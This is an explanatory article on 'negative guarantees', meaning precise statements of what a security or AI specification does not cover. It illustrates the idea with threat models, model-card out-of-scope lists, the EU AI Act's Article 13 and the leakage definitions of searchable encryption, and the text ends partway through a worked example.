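# Negative Guarantees in AI Safety: Stating What a Definition or Model Does Not Cover

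## What a negative guarantee is and where the idea comes from

A negative guarantee is a precise account of the situations and failures that a definition, model or system does not address. A positive guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds against stated threats under stated conditions. The contrast comes from *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), a New York University paper on what the AI community can learn from computer security.

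The maker of a bicycle lock may guarantee that the shackle withstands hand-held bolt cutters for five minutes, which is a positive guarantee. A buyer also needs a negative guarantee, a statement that the maker makes no claim about picking, powered grinders, or a thief lifting the locked bicycle over the top of a short post. In that last case, the thief gets the bicycle even though the lock performs as guaranteed.

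An AI system can likewise contribute to harm while meeting all of its guarantees. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a language model that writes persuasive emails. A marketer and a fraudster can ask it for the same text. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but the fraudster doesn't need to get around that training because the request looks like any other.

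In security engineering, a threat model is the part of a specification that sets out who or what may cause harm, with what abilities, and under what conditions the designers claim protection. The scope of a guarantee is the set of situations in which its authors claim it holds. Authors often add an exclusion list of particular situations that are out of scope. This usually leaves a remainder of situations that are neither in scope nor on the list. A reader cannot tell whether the authors thought a situation in the remainder was covered, thought it was impossible to protect against, or never considered it.

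A negative guarantee means that a system's designers make no claim about how it will behave in situations outside its scope. The system may still behave perfectly well in them.

### Security as a negative requirement

The idea is much older than the term. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use of information, which they called a "negative kind of requirement". They wrote that it is hard to prove a system meets this requirement because "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated".

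One of their examples, an airline's reservation system, helps show why. The airline wants its agents to be able to book seats, and it may also want to stop them from printing a flight's full passenger list. One successful booking shows that an agent can book, but no single test shows that an agent can never get the list, because the tester may have missed a route to it, such as another program, a borrowed password, or a printout left in a bin.

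Saltzer and Schroeder therefore warned that concentrating on a few protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", may create false confidence in the whole system. Their list of security techniques includes passwords, locking the computer room, and shielding the machine so that nobody can pick up its electromagnetic radiation. Even flawless passwords would not stop someone in the next building from picking up that radiation with an aerial. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the warning to their own tutorial, telling readers that it concentrates on protection and authentication mechanisms and that such a narrow view is dangerous. Their definition of protection also excludes features that only prevent accidents, because a user can deliberately bypass them.

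*Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that the tutorial grew out of a 1974 article by Saltzer on Multics, an early multi-user system. On a page of the tutorial reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), Saltzer and Schroeder report that penetration exercises had been carried out on a large number of general-purpose systems, and that in every one, users could write programs that reached information they had no right to see.

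A negative guarantee is a designer's statement of which threats a design anticipates and where the claim stops. The idea comes from negative requirements, which are requirements that something must never happen. Nobody can show that they have anticipated every threat to such a requirement, but a designer can at least state which ones the design covers.

### The argument of Hall, Mundahl and Park

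Hall and colleagues start from a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set down in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security researchers built on this a habit of openness about designs, and about the limits of designs too. According to Hall and colleagues, the threat model and assumptions of a system delineate four things:

1. what functionality, confidentiality and robustness the designers mean the system to guarantee;
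2. against which kinds of threat;
3. under what conditions;
4. "implicitly or explicitly", which functionality the designers do not guarantee and which threats the system does not protect against.

Items 1 to 3 together make up a positive guarantee, and item 4 is the negative one. The phrase "implicitly or explicitly" is there because even in security, a reader often has to work out item 4 from the other three.

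The authors give several reasons for making the threat model explicit. If an assumption turns out to be false, other researchers can quickly find and discard the work that depends on it. Stating an assumption also encourages people to test it or find ways around it, as the known weakness of passwords led to fingerprint readers and two-factor authentication. Developers and users can plan for the failures that the threat model leaves open, and judge where a tool is risky or where they should not use it at all. Later researchers can refine the model. These reasons rest on the view that nobody can write one specification of "security" for every purpose, so no certificate of "secure enough" can be general either.

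Hall and colleagues credit AI research with progress on positive guarantees, but report "less depth of engagement with negative guarantees". They consider it an important first step to mention a few things that are out of scope. They also ask for a complete characterisation, which is a description of scope that classifies even the threats its writers did not foresee. Their criterion is that anyone who thinks of a threat can read a concise threat model and "straightforwardly ascertain whether and how it is in scope".

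The paper does not name this criterion, so it is called the "scope test" here. Authors normally check a specification against the threats they have in mind, but in this test the reader supplies the threat after publication. The specification must also be concise, because a reader might not be able to find the answer in a list of a thousand exclusions, even if it is there. The paper acknowledges that the goal is complex and will take time, and cites work by Stadler and colleagues on least-privilege learning as an example of progress.

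### What the claim about AI research rests on

The claim that AI research neglects negative guarantees is an impression, based on what Hall and colleagues "have seen". They did not sample papers, count anything, or compare AI research with security research on the same scale.

Their citations do not fill the gap. For "candidate definitions of robustness, fairness, and privacy" they cite NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is guidance for organisations that manage AI risks, not a research paper that defines fairness and proves theorems about it, so it is weak evidence of how deeply researchers who write such papers examine the limits of their definitions. The framework also calls for negative statements of its own. Under its *Measure* guidance, organisations should document the risks and trustworthiness characteristics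 "that will not – or cannot – be measured". NIST is now revising the framework.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys research in a neighbouring field, cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. It sorts 496 guarantee statements by type: safety accounts for 27 per cent, feasibility 19, performance 18, reliability 16, robustness 11, resilience 4 and security 1. The survey concludes that most of this work concerns nominal conditions, where nothing disturbs or attacks the system, but adds that the low figure for security partly reflects the choice of papers. A similar count for AI would be useful, but it would not show how carefully researchers describe what they do not guarantee.

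Hall and colleagues' paper is about transparency, and they state that security for AI systems is not their focus. Negative guarantees take up about a paragraph of the argument. The paper applies the lesson from security to AI by analogy. Security in the broad sense means building systems that stay dependable when people attack them or things go wrong, and calls for transparent AI share that concern. The analogy is reasonable, but it supports the usefulness of negative guarantees better than it supports the claim that AI researchers neglect them, which is a hypothesis to check field by field.

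### One paper's term for a practice with other names

No later author seems to have adopted "negative guarantee" in this sense, though this is hard to confirm, so it is safest to treat it as one paper's term. The practice is widespread, and other authors describe it in the vocabulary of their own fields.

For more than twenty years, internet engineers have had written advice on stating what a protocol's security does not cover. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) advises people who write internet standards on how to discuss security. It devotes a chapter to "the Internet threat model", with a section on more limited threat models. It also separates confidentiality, data integrity and authentication of the other party, and points out that not every application requires all three. A reader who keeps these properties separate will not mistake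 a promise of confidentiality for a promise that the message arrived unaltered.

Software researchers may limit a guarantee to a declared set of faults. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) describes a program that checks whether the files in a published release of an AI agent fit together. The paper defines a set of faults, *F*, and claims that a release that passes contains no fault from *F* that the researchers modelled and implemented correctly. It also says that the check gives no protection against undeclared faults, a bad method in the underlying domain, or a bug that the checker shares with the program that generated the files. Undeclared faults are all those outside *F*, including any that nobody has yet imagined.

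In AI safety the boundaries are often broader and less sharp. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the severe risks of artificial general intelligence into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on technical approaches to the first two. Readers can easily see that structural risks are not the focus of the technical work. It is harder to tell whether a particular accident falls within that focus, because readers must first decide whether it counts as a mistake or as misalignment, and the four headings may not be enough to decide.

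### A classifier with twelve situations

A small invented example shows how a specification with a sound guarantee and an honest exclusion list can still fail the scope test. Suppose that a company sells an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a photograph. Things can go wrong for it in ways that differ along three lines:

- who changes the input: nobody (the change is an accident) or an attacker;
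- what changes: the pixels, the position of the object, or the lighting;
- when: during training or during deployment, which is the period of actual use.

There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 situations. The company guarantees the label in one of them, where an attacker alters pixels during deployment. It also publishes two exclusions, "lighting" and "attacks during training".

| Who | What changes | During training | During deployment |
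|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Pixels | unclassified | unclassified |
| Nobody | Position | unclassified | unclassified |
| Nobody | Lighting | excluded | excluded |
| Attacker | Pixels | excluded | **guaranteed** |
| Attacker | Position | excluded | unclassified |
| Attacker | Lighting | excluded | excluded |

"Lighting" removes four situations and "attacks during training" removes three. An attacker who changes the lighting during training falls under both, so together they remove six. With one situation guaranteed and six excluded, five are left over:

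- accidental pixel changes during training, such as a faulty sensor that speckled some of the training photographs;
- accidental pixel changes during deployment, such as dust on the lens;
- accidental changes of position during training, such as a batch of photographs taken at a slant;
- accidental changes of position during deployment, such as a camera that has slipped on its bracket;
- an attacker who changes the position of the object during deployment, for instance by turning a sign on its post.

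These are ordinary events, and a buyer is more likely to meet a slipped camera than a skilled attacker. Readers may guess wrong about two of the five. The turned sign resembles the guaranteed case in two respects out of three, so a hurried reader may assume it is covered. Whether dust on the lens is covered depends on what the company did. If it proved that no pixel change up to a certain size alters the label, then dust that changes the pixels by no more than that is covered, because an attacker could have made the same change. If it only tested the classifier against one attack program, the result doesn't establish anything about dust. The published specification doesn't make clear which the company did.

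Adding more exclusions would shrink the remainder, but only for the situations that the company thinks of, a weakness that real model documentation shares.

### What completeness requires

Hall and colleagues do not say what a complete characterisation would need to contain. The four requirements below are an inference from the classifier example and do not come from their paper.

The five leftover cases could be identified only because the three kinds of variation were stated. A buyer who reads only the guarantee and the two exclusions cannot tell that accidents are missing altogether. Whoever writes a specification therefore has to state which kinds of variation they considered, as well as their conclusions about them.

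A rule with a default covers every case, including those a list would leave out. The simplest such rule is that anything not expressly guaranteed is outside the guarantee. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar rule for access to files. In the passage that Levchenko reproduced, they advise designers to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", so that refusal is the default. They reasoned that the designers of a large system will consider some objects inadequately, and that a mistaken refusal soon comes to light whereas mistaken access may go unnoticed. The same reasoning applies to a specification, because a buyer who wrongly believes that a situation is out of scope will ask or run a test, while one who wrongly believes that it is covered may find out after an accident.

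**The reader must be able to apply the rule.** A company might guarantee that an image's label will stay the same under "any change that leaves the meaning of the picture intact". In principle this rule sorts every change into covered or not covered, but two careful readers could disagree about a half-covered stop sign. Other rules depend on facts the reader lacks. If a guarantee holds only for images that resemble the training data, and the company keeps that data secret, an outsider can't tell which images are covered. In this case the scope test does depend on transparency. Readers may also lack the technical expertise to apply a rule. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) argue in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* that technical qualifiers in computer science can decide what a system does to people while staying opaque to the lawyers and regulators who have to govern it.

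**A negative guarantee should separate "known to fail" from "unknown".** "Out of scope" can mean that engineers tried the classifier at dusk and it failed, or that nobody tried. The buyer needs to install a lamp in the first case and run a trial in the second. This requirement goes a little beyond the wording of Hall and colleagues, who ask whether and how a threat is in scope but do not ask authors to classify what is out of scope.

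The company could meet all four with a statement that is less flattering than the original but hardly longer: "We considered changes to pixels, position and lighting, accidental or deliberate, in training and in deployment. We guarantee the label against deliberate pixel changes in deployment. In our tests the classifier failed when the lighting changed in deployment. We have not examined the rest." This sorts the twelve situations into one that is guaranteed, two where the classifier is known to fail, and nine where the result is unknown.

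### Completeness about systems too complex to model

Hall and colleagues argue for modelling because AI systems and their requirements are too complex to model fully, but in the same passage they ask authors to strive for a complete account of what a model leaves out. These positions are in tension. If nobody can list everything that may happen to a system, it is hard to see how anyone could list everything the guarantee doesn't cover.

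One reply is that completeness can be relative to a stated space. The company that sells the classifier has to say which kinds of variation it considered and cover all of them, but it does not have to know everything that can happen to a photograph. Hall and colleagues themselves suggest this when they write that explicit modelling can "embrace this incompleteness" and mark out what remains unclear.

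Cryptographers have been doing this for a long time, and with a precision that image classifiers do not allow. Judson and Feigenbaum give the example of the Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, on which some encryption schemes depend. Take an algebraic group, a set whose elements can be multiplied together, with an element *g* whose powers produce the whole group. Choose the exponents *x*, *y* and *z* at random. An attacker sees gˣ and gʸ, followed either by gˣʸ or by the unrelated gᶻ, and has to tell which. The assumption is that for every attacking algorithm *A* that uses randomness and runs in polynomial time,

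|Pr[A(gˣ, gʸ, gᶻ) = 1] − Pr[A(gˣ, gʸ, gˣʸ) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

*A* also receives a description of the group, which is left out here. The number *n* is the security parameter, which sets the size of the problem, and negl(n) eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial in *n* as *n* grows. Informally, no such attacker behaves noticeably differently in the two cases.

The statement concerns *every* algorithm of the kind described, so a reader can tell whether it covers an attack that nobody has invented yet. The reader needs to know only how the new algorithm's running time grows and what sort of computer it runs on. Judson and Feigenbaum note that the standard model of cryptography assumes an attacker with a classical computer, so an attack by quantum computer is clearly outside it. Readers can make these distinctions even though the assumption is unproven. Researchers believe it for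 particular groups, but a new algorithm could still refute it.

The choice of space remains a weak point, because a statement about every attacking algorithm may not cover who picks the group and other fixed values used in a real product. A dishonest party who picks them can secretly hold information that makes the assumption worthless as a safeguard. Judson and Feigenbaum consider it almost certain that this happened with DUAL_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator widely believed to have contained a backdoor for the US National Security Agency.

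Ordinary software has the same problem. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) examines code that takes card payments through the processor Finix. Its first model covers one payment attempt, with lost requests, lost responses, retries and every ordering of the actions of customers and staff. Five more kinds of failure, such as a failed database write, can be switched on. Even an exhaustive search of this model cannot reveal what goes wrong between one attempt and the next. The paper therefore adds a second model with two attempts, which exposed another gap. It also states that one property, concerning declined payments, was not checked because it depends on what staff do and not on the code.

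Relative completeness therefore answers part of the objection. It lets readers see where the analysis ended, and it gave the payment researchers a definite place to look next. But an author can also achieve it trivially by choosing a tiny space and sorting it perfectly. The scope test partly guards against this because readers can apply it to any threat they think of, and they will see that a specification is of little use if its author considered no realistic threats. Boundaries can also be unclear. Rain on a camera lens, for example, both changes the pixels and darkens the scene. If readers cannot place rain in the company's space, the company has not finished describing that space.

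### Impossibility theorems

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system can meet every requirement in a given set at once. People sometimes mistake a negative guarantee for an impossibility theorem, which causes problems in both directions.

Some negative statements apply to only one definition or system. "Our definition does not cover lighting" leaves open that another team may write a definition that does, and "This classifier fails at dusk" describes a fault that better training might fix. An impossibility theorem applies to every system that meets its premises, including systems not yet built, and the only way around it is to weaken a requirement or change a premise. Saltzer and Schroeder were describing the state of the art, not a theorem, when they remarked in 1975 that no complete method existed "yet" for building large general-purpose systems without security flaws. An engineer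 who mistook their remark for a theorem would have stopped looking for such a method. The opposite mistake can lead an engineer to spend years trying to satisfy requirements that contradict each other.

An impossibility theorem can support a negative guarantee. Suppose someone has proved that no classifier can have both property P and property Q, and a company guarantees that its product has P. If the product satisfies the premises of the proof, the buyer knows without testing that it lacks Q, and so learns of a whole class of failures that was previously unknown.

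## Out-of-scope lists in model documentation

The most common negative statement in AI is a short list of uses a model is not intended for. Developers usually put it in a model card, a document of a page or two that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) because people choosing a model had no systematic way to learn where it performed badly. Users of face recognition and other commercial systems had been discovering the errors themselves, after companies had deployed the models.

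The proposed card has nine sections, including training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations. "Intended Use" has a field for out-of-scope uses. There, developers should name technology that people might confuse with the model, and related contexts in which users might try it. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. In another, the developers of a classifier for black-and-white images direct users with colour photographs to a different model.

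Readers can apply both exclusions without much expertise, since a simple program can count tokens and anyone can see whether a photograph has colour. But both concern an honest user who supplies the wrong input. A developer could fill in the field conscientiously without thinking about an attacker, such as someone who writes 200 tokens of disguised abuse to get past a filter for toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their sections "are not intended to be complete or exhaustive", and they expect developers to adapt them.

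### How often developers state limits

Nearly every popular model now has a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, as of January 2026. They found cards for 498 models and safety-specific fields in 376 (75.2 per cent). Only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists a developer's prohibited or restricted uses. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found cards for 993 of 1,000 top models. Coverage is much lower across the whole platform, where *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of models had a card and the median card was 238 words long.

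Chae and colleagues found that safety sections in model cards often rely on broad disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Developers frequently leave out how they tested the model, which failures they saw, and which kinds of attack make it less safe.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on eleven topics. Roughly 60 per cent of the cards included something about out-of-scope uses, compared with more than 90 per cent for the model's architecture. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. The sample is small, and exclusions are easy to miss because developers put usage information under 97 different section names. The paper also proposes a 100-point scoring scheme for documentation, which gives 3 points to out-of-scope uses and 4 to architecture.

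The most detailed comparison between sections uses older data. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Only 32,111 models (about 43 per cent) had cards, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers sorted the cards' sections by topic using keywords in their titles and text, which worked for 89.5 per cent of sections, and then counted how many cards had each kind.

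| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Only about 7 per cent of the models on the platform came with a limitations section, because most had no card at all. After adjusting for model type, Liang and colleagues estimated that the share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3. Of the sections on uses, 8.1 per cent mentioned misuse or out-of-scope use, compared with 44.6 per cent for the top 100 models.

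These figures show whether developers mentioned a topic, not how well they wrote about it. They also can't show whether documentation has improved since 2022, because Chae and colleagues counted something different. Automated counts can also miss text. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a program to convert the pages of 97,940 models into machine-readable inventories. The model-card section of these inventories was on average only 19.5 per cent complete, and limitations were among the weak fields. However, only 211 inventories contained a meaningful description of the model, even though many cards run to hundreds of words, so the program probably missed text that developers had written.

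Popular models tend to have fuller cards, but the extra material is not always about the models' limits. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 models in *Learning From the Best* and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and links. They measured 31 features of the cards, but not whether a card mentions limitations. Within the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relation between downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in a card. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using such keywords more densely than Alibaba's Qwen team.

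Some developers leave exclusions out because they don't know what to write. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms. The interviewees were unsure which properties of a model they could measure, and they had no clear norm for who should document unintended uses. The original developer cannot foresee everything others will build on a model, and those others may know little about its training. Hugging Face's research, which Liang and colleagues cite, identified the sections on limitations and uses as the hardest to write.

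### A football application and three threats

Even a carefully written list can leave it unclear whether it covers ordinary threats. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes prompt cards, which adapt the model card to applications that people build by prompting an existing language model. Its example is a chat application about footballers who played in the men's Premier League in 2017–18. The application's developers list education as the primary use. They exclude professional scouting, mainly because the application can do so little but also because the data is old. They also exclude "queries not relating to the data at hand".

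This is a good short list. A professional club can see that it shouldn't sign a player on the application's advice, and a user can see that it is no place to ask about the weather. The stated reason is useful too, because a club that thought of loading newer data would know that this alone wouldn't be enough. But a reader could easily think of threats like these:

- A journalist quotes the application's unflattering assessment of a named player in a newspaper. This is neither professional scouting nor an unrelated query, but it isn't clearly education either.
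- A student asks how many goals a player scored, and the application invents a number. The student is using it exactly as the developers intended, and the two exclusions give no indication of how far to trust the answer.
- A prankster types instructions that make the application insult a real player. The conversation is about a player in the data, so the exclusion of unrelated queries does not clearly apply.

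The developers could settle each of these questions with another sentence. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a separate "Scope" field for known issues that a developer cannot or will not fix, with the example "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." A prompt injection is text that an attacker supplies to override the developer's instructions, so this line would answer the question about the prankster. It would leave the journalist's and the student's questions unanswered, and another reader would soon think of a fourth threat.

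### Why listing is not enough

The football card has the same weakness as the classifier with twelve situations, whose maker left five unclassified. A reader who finds nothing in the card about invented statistics cannot tell whether the developers tested for them and were satisfied, never considered them, or still do not know how often they occur. A teacher who assumes the best will let a class rely on the answers when it would be wiser to check a sample first.

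An out-of-scope list can encourage readers to assume that any use it leaves out is fine. Lawyers have a maxim that to mention one thing is to exclude others, and people often read lists this way. If a list excludes professional scouting, for example, a reader may reasonably infer that amateur scouting is acceptable. A longer list might strengthen this impression because it looks complete.

Authors can list only what they have thought of, and automation does not obviously change this. Toma and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to draft model cards from a model's files and associated papers. In a test on 48 models, more than half of the drafts were entirely correct. The drafts were less similar to the original cards in sections that call for interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. Papers were the most important input, which suggests that the program works best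 when someone has already written down the relevant facts.

Toma and colleagues also built a program that rearranges existing cards into a standard template. They instruct it to write "Not available" under any heading for which the original card has no content. This is a modest improvement on leaving the heading out, because readers can see that something is missing, though they still cannot tell why.

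An item on an out-of-scope list also rarely explains how a model fails. For example, a moderator can't tell from a warning against using a toxic-comment classifier on texts shorter than 100 tokens whether the classifier is slightly less accurate on short comments or labels them all harmless. The moderator could accept a small loss of accuracy, but would need a different filter if the classifier let all short abusive comments through.

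The phrase "out of scope" is ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues use it for tasks to which a model is not suited, while *Building Trust* uses it for problems that the developer does not intend to fix. Readers may also take it as a prohibition, which belongs in an acceptable use policy. A prohibition gives no information about performance, since a developer may forbid people to write fraudulent emails with a model that writes them very well. A prohibition may also not be binding. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 per cent of the 500 models they examined had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which in their view do not legally allow restrictions on use.

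Exclusions can also go out of date when someone modifies the model. Developers often fine-tune a published model by training it further on their own data, then publish the result as a new model. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the original models to produce toxic content. A developer who copies the original model's card may therefore copy an out-of-scope list that doesn't fit the new model.

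### What lists do well

Out-of-scope lists are nevertheless easy to write, because a developer doesn't need a theory of every possible misuse. They work well against mistakes that people are likely to make. Liang and colleagues quote a warning from a model card that the model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". Someone will be tempted to use a medical model that way, and the warning may stop them.

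Liang and colleagues also tested how adding detailed cards to popular models with little or no documentation affects downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 such models, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent on average in one of two batches, with no significant change in a control group. The other batch showed no clear effect. The experiment was small, but fuller documentation does not seem to have driven users away.

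This supports Hall and colleagues' view that naming exclusions is an important first step. It also makes the low completion rates harder to excuse, at least where developers already know about a limit and only have to write it down.

### Completing a list with a default rule

Defenders of out-of-scope lists have a simple answer to the problem of uses the list omits. The developer can state that any use not listed as intended is out of scope. This leaves no gaps, even if the developer thought of few exclusions, and gives every reader a rule to apply.

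Formally this works, but readers have to decide what counts as an intended use. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define intended uses "as broadly or narrowly" as they like. For a model built simply to label images, they suggest listing that task as the primary intended use. On a literal reading, a hospital that labels X-rays with the model is then using it as intended. A narrower definition helps, but its boundaries can still be unclear. Mitchell and colleagues mention plant recognition in the Pacific Northwest as a possible intended use, and a walker in northern California would have to decide whether she is in that region. Intended uses are even harder to delimit for general-purpose language models, because developers intend them for an open-ended range of tasks.

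The default rule also classifies uses, whereas the scope test concerns threats, which can arise during an intended use. For example, a walker in Oregon might photograph a poisonous water hemlock that the plant-recognition model labels as wild carrot. The rule does not exclude her use, because she was identifying a plant in the right region, but she cannot learn from the rule whether the developer vouches for the answer.

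The developer could change the rule so that anything the card does not expressly guarantee is out of scope. This covers threats as well as uses, and it is sound advice for a specification that contains a guarantee. Model cards, however, typically report how a model scored on test data, which is not a guarantee of future performance. If a card contains no guarantee, the revised rule places everything out of scope. The card is then complete, but the rule does not help a buyer compare two models whose cards both lack guarantees.

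Nor does either version of the rule separate known failures from untested uses, which a good list might have done.

Default rules are more effective when something enforces them. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access to files by default, which a computer can enforce. But a downloaded model will run on whatever input its new owner supplies. Chae and colleagues point out that developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, often have no practical way to monitor how people use it.

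A default rule is still worth including because it makes clear that the developer promises nothing about unlisted uses and that readers need to investigate them. Someone still has to do that investigation, and the developer is often better placed to do it than the reader.

### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some developers to go further than a default rule. Article 13 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use to screen job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must supply instructions to deployers, the organisations that use it. These instructions must state the system's intended purpose and describe "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

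The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A provider therefore cannot meet the duty by declaring every unlisted use out of scope. For example, if the provider of a recruitment system can foresee that employers will use it on CVs in languages it handles badly, and that good candidates may be passed over as a result, the instructions must describe that risk. Article 13 also requires providers to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels.

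Providers do not have to comply yet. The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates.

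Even once it applies, Article 13 will cover only known and foreseeable circumstances, and deployers may disagree with providers about what was foreseeable. For example, job applicants can hide instructions to a language model in white text on a white page. Few providers would have foreseen this trick before such models read CVs, but any provider should foresee it now. If a deployer thinks of a newer trick that the instructions for use don't mention, the deployer will not know whether the provider tested for it and saw no risk, or never thought of it.

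## Searchable encryption and its statement of what leaks

Researchers in searchable encryption, a branch of cryptography, list everything that a system may reveal and then prove that it reveals nothing else. A model card, by contrast, lists only some of the uses that its developer does not vouch for, and readers have to guess about the rest.

Suppose that a firm keeps its emails on a rented server. It encrypts them so that the operator, the company that runs the server, cannot read them. Ordinary encryption also makes them impossible to search, so to find every email about a merger the firm would have to download and decrypt the whole collection. Searchable symmetric encryption avoids this in four steps:

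1. The firm generates a secret key.
2. It builds an index that links each word to the emails containing it, encrypts the index, and uploads it with the encrypted emails.
3. To search for a word, it uses the key to turn the word into a trapdoor, a string of bits that works on the index but does not spell out the word.
4. The server applies the trapdoor to the index, finds the identifiers of the matching emails, and returns those emails.

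The operator cannot read the emails but can see which ones the server returns. Oblivious RAM, an older technique, hides even this by disguising every access to the server's memory, but it is slow. *Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (Curtmola, Garay and colleagues, 2006) compares the work a server does for each document it returns. With oblivious RAM, the work grows with the cube of the logarithm of the number of documents, which is about 8,000 for a million documents, ignoring constants. With the paper's own schemes, the work does not grow with the number of documents, but in exchange some information leaks.

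### Defining security by what may leak

Before 2006, researchers typically called a searchable encryption scheme secure if it leaked nothing except the results of each search. Curtmola and colleagues knew of no scheme other than oblivious RAM that met this description. The faster schemes always turned the same word into the same trapdoor, so the operator could also see when a client repeated a search. One formal definition was so loose that every scheme satisfied it, including insecure ones. In *How to Search on Encrypted Data*, Kamara recalls that he and his co-authors noticed earlier definitions did not explicitly capture the leakage.

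Their own definition has three ingredients:

- The *history* is the collection of documents together with the words that the client searches for. The client wants to hide all of it.
- The *view* is what the operator sees, mainly the encrypted documents, the encrypted index and the trapdoors.
- The *trace* is exactly what the designers are willing to reveal about the history. Later authors call it the leakage, and the rule that computes it from a history is a leakage function.

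SSE-1, the faster of the paper's two schemes, leaks four things: the number of documents, their total encrypted size, the identifiers of the documents that match each search (the access pattern), and which searches are for the same word (the search pattern).

Cryptographers use a simulator to define what it means for the view to reveal nothing beyond the leakage. The simulator is a program that receives the leakage, but not the documents, the search words or the key, and has to fabricate a view from it. It might fill a fake index with random bits and make fake trapdoors that return the right identifiers. The scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm can tell the fabricated view from the real one.

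Write V(H) for the view that a history H produces and L(H) for its leakage. For every polynomial-time algorithm *A* there must be a polynomial-time simulator *S* such that, for every history H,

|Pr[A(V(H)) = 1] − Pr[A(S(L(H))) = 1]| ≤ negl(k),

where *k* is the security parameter. The inequality has the same form as the Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, and it too covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet. This is the form that later papers generally use. In the 2006 version, the simulator has to compute whatever an adversary could compute from the view.

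Curtmola and colleagues proved that their version is equivalent to a simpler-sounding test. An adversary makes up two histories with the same length and trace, and receives the view of one. The scheme passes if the adversary cannot identify which history the view came from noticeably more than half the time.

"Searchable Symmetric Encryption: Improved Definitions and Efficient Constructions" distinguishes clients who decide on all their searches in advance from clients who choose each search after seeing earlier results, as most people do. Its security proof for SSE-1 covers only searches decided in advance. The proof for SSE-2 covers both kinds, but SSE-2 needs more communication and storage.

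### Why the list has no gaps

Suppose the operator had a program that could work out from the real view how many different words the emails contain. The program would have to do equally well on the fabricated view, because otherwise its answers would expose the fabrication. But the simulator made the fabricated view from the leakage alone, so the operator can't work out anything from the real view that couldn't also be worked out from the leakage.

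A reader can tell whether the scheme reveals a fact about the emails or the searches by checking whether that fact follows from the leakage. The number of different words does not follow from the leakage of SSE-1, so the scheme does not reveal it. The definition therefore has the default rule that a complete characterisation needs, and it passes the scope test of Hall and colleagues with regard to information.

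The definition also makes designers deal with leaks they might never have thought to list. SSE-1 stores an array with one entry for every pairing of a word with a document that contains it. If the firm made this array only as long as necessary, the operator could compare its length with the total size of the emails and discover whether any email used a word twice. The leakage does not include this fact, so a simulator could not compute the right length for the fake array, and the security proof would fail. Curtmola and colleagues therefore fill the array with random entries up to a length that depends only on the total size. They pad another table to hide the number of different words.

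It also matters that the definition covers the whole view at once. The paper reports that a scheme's trapdoors can reveal nothing on their own but reveal the entire search word to anyone who also has the index.

### A search of four emails

Even a scheme that meets the definition perfectly can give away a search. Suppose that the firm has four emails containing these words:

| Word | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 |
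|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | yes | yes | no | yes |
| holiday | yes | no | no | yes |
| lunch | yes | no | yes | no |
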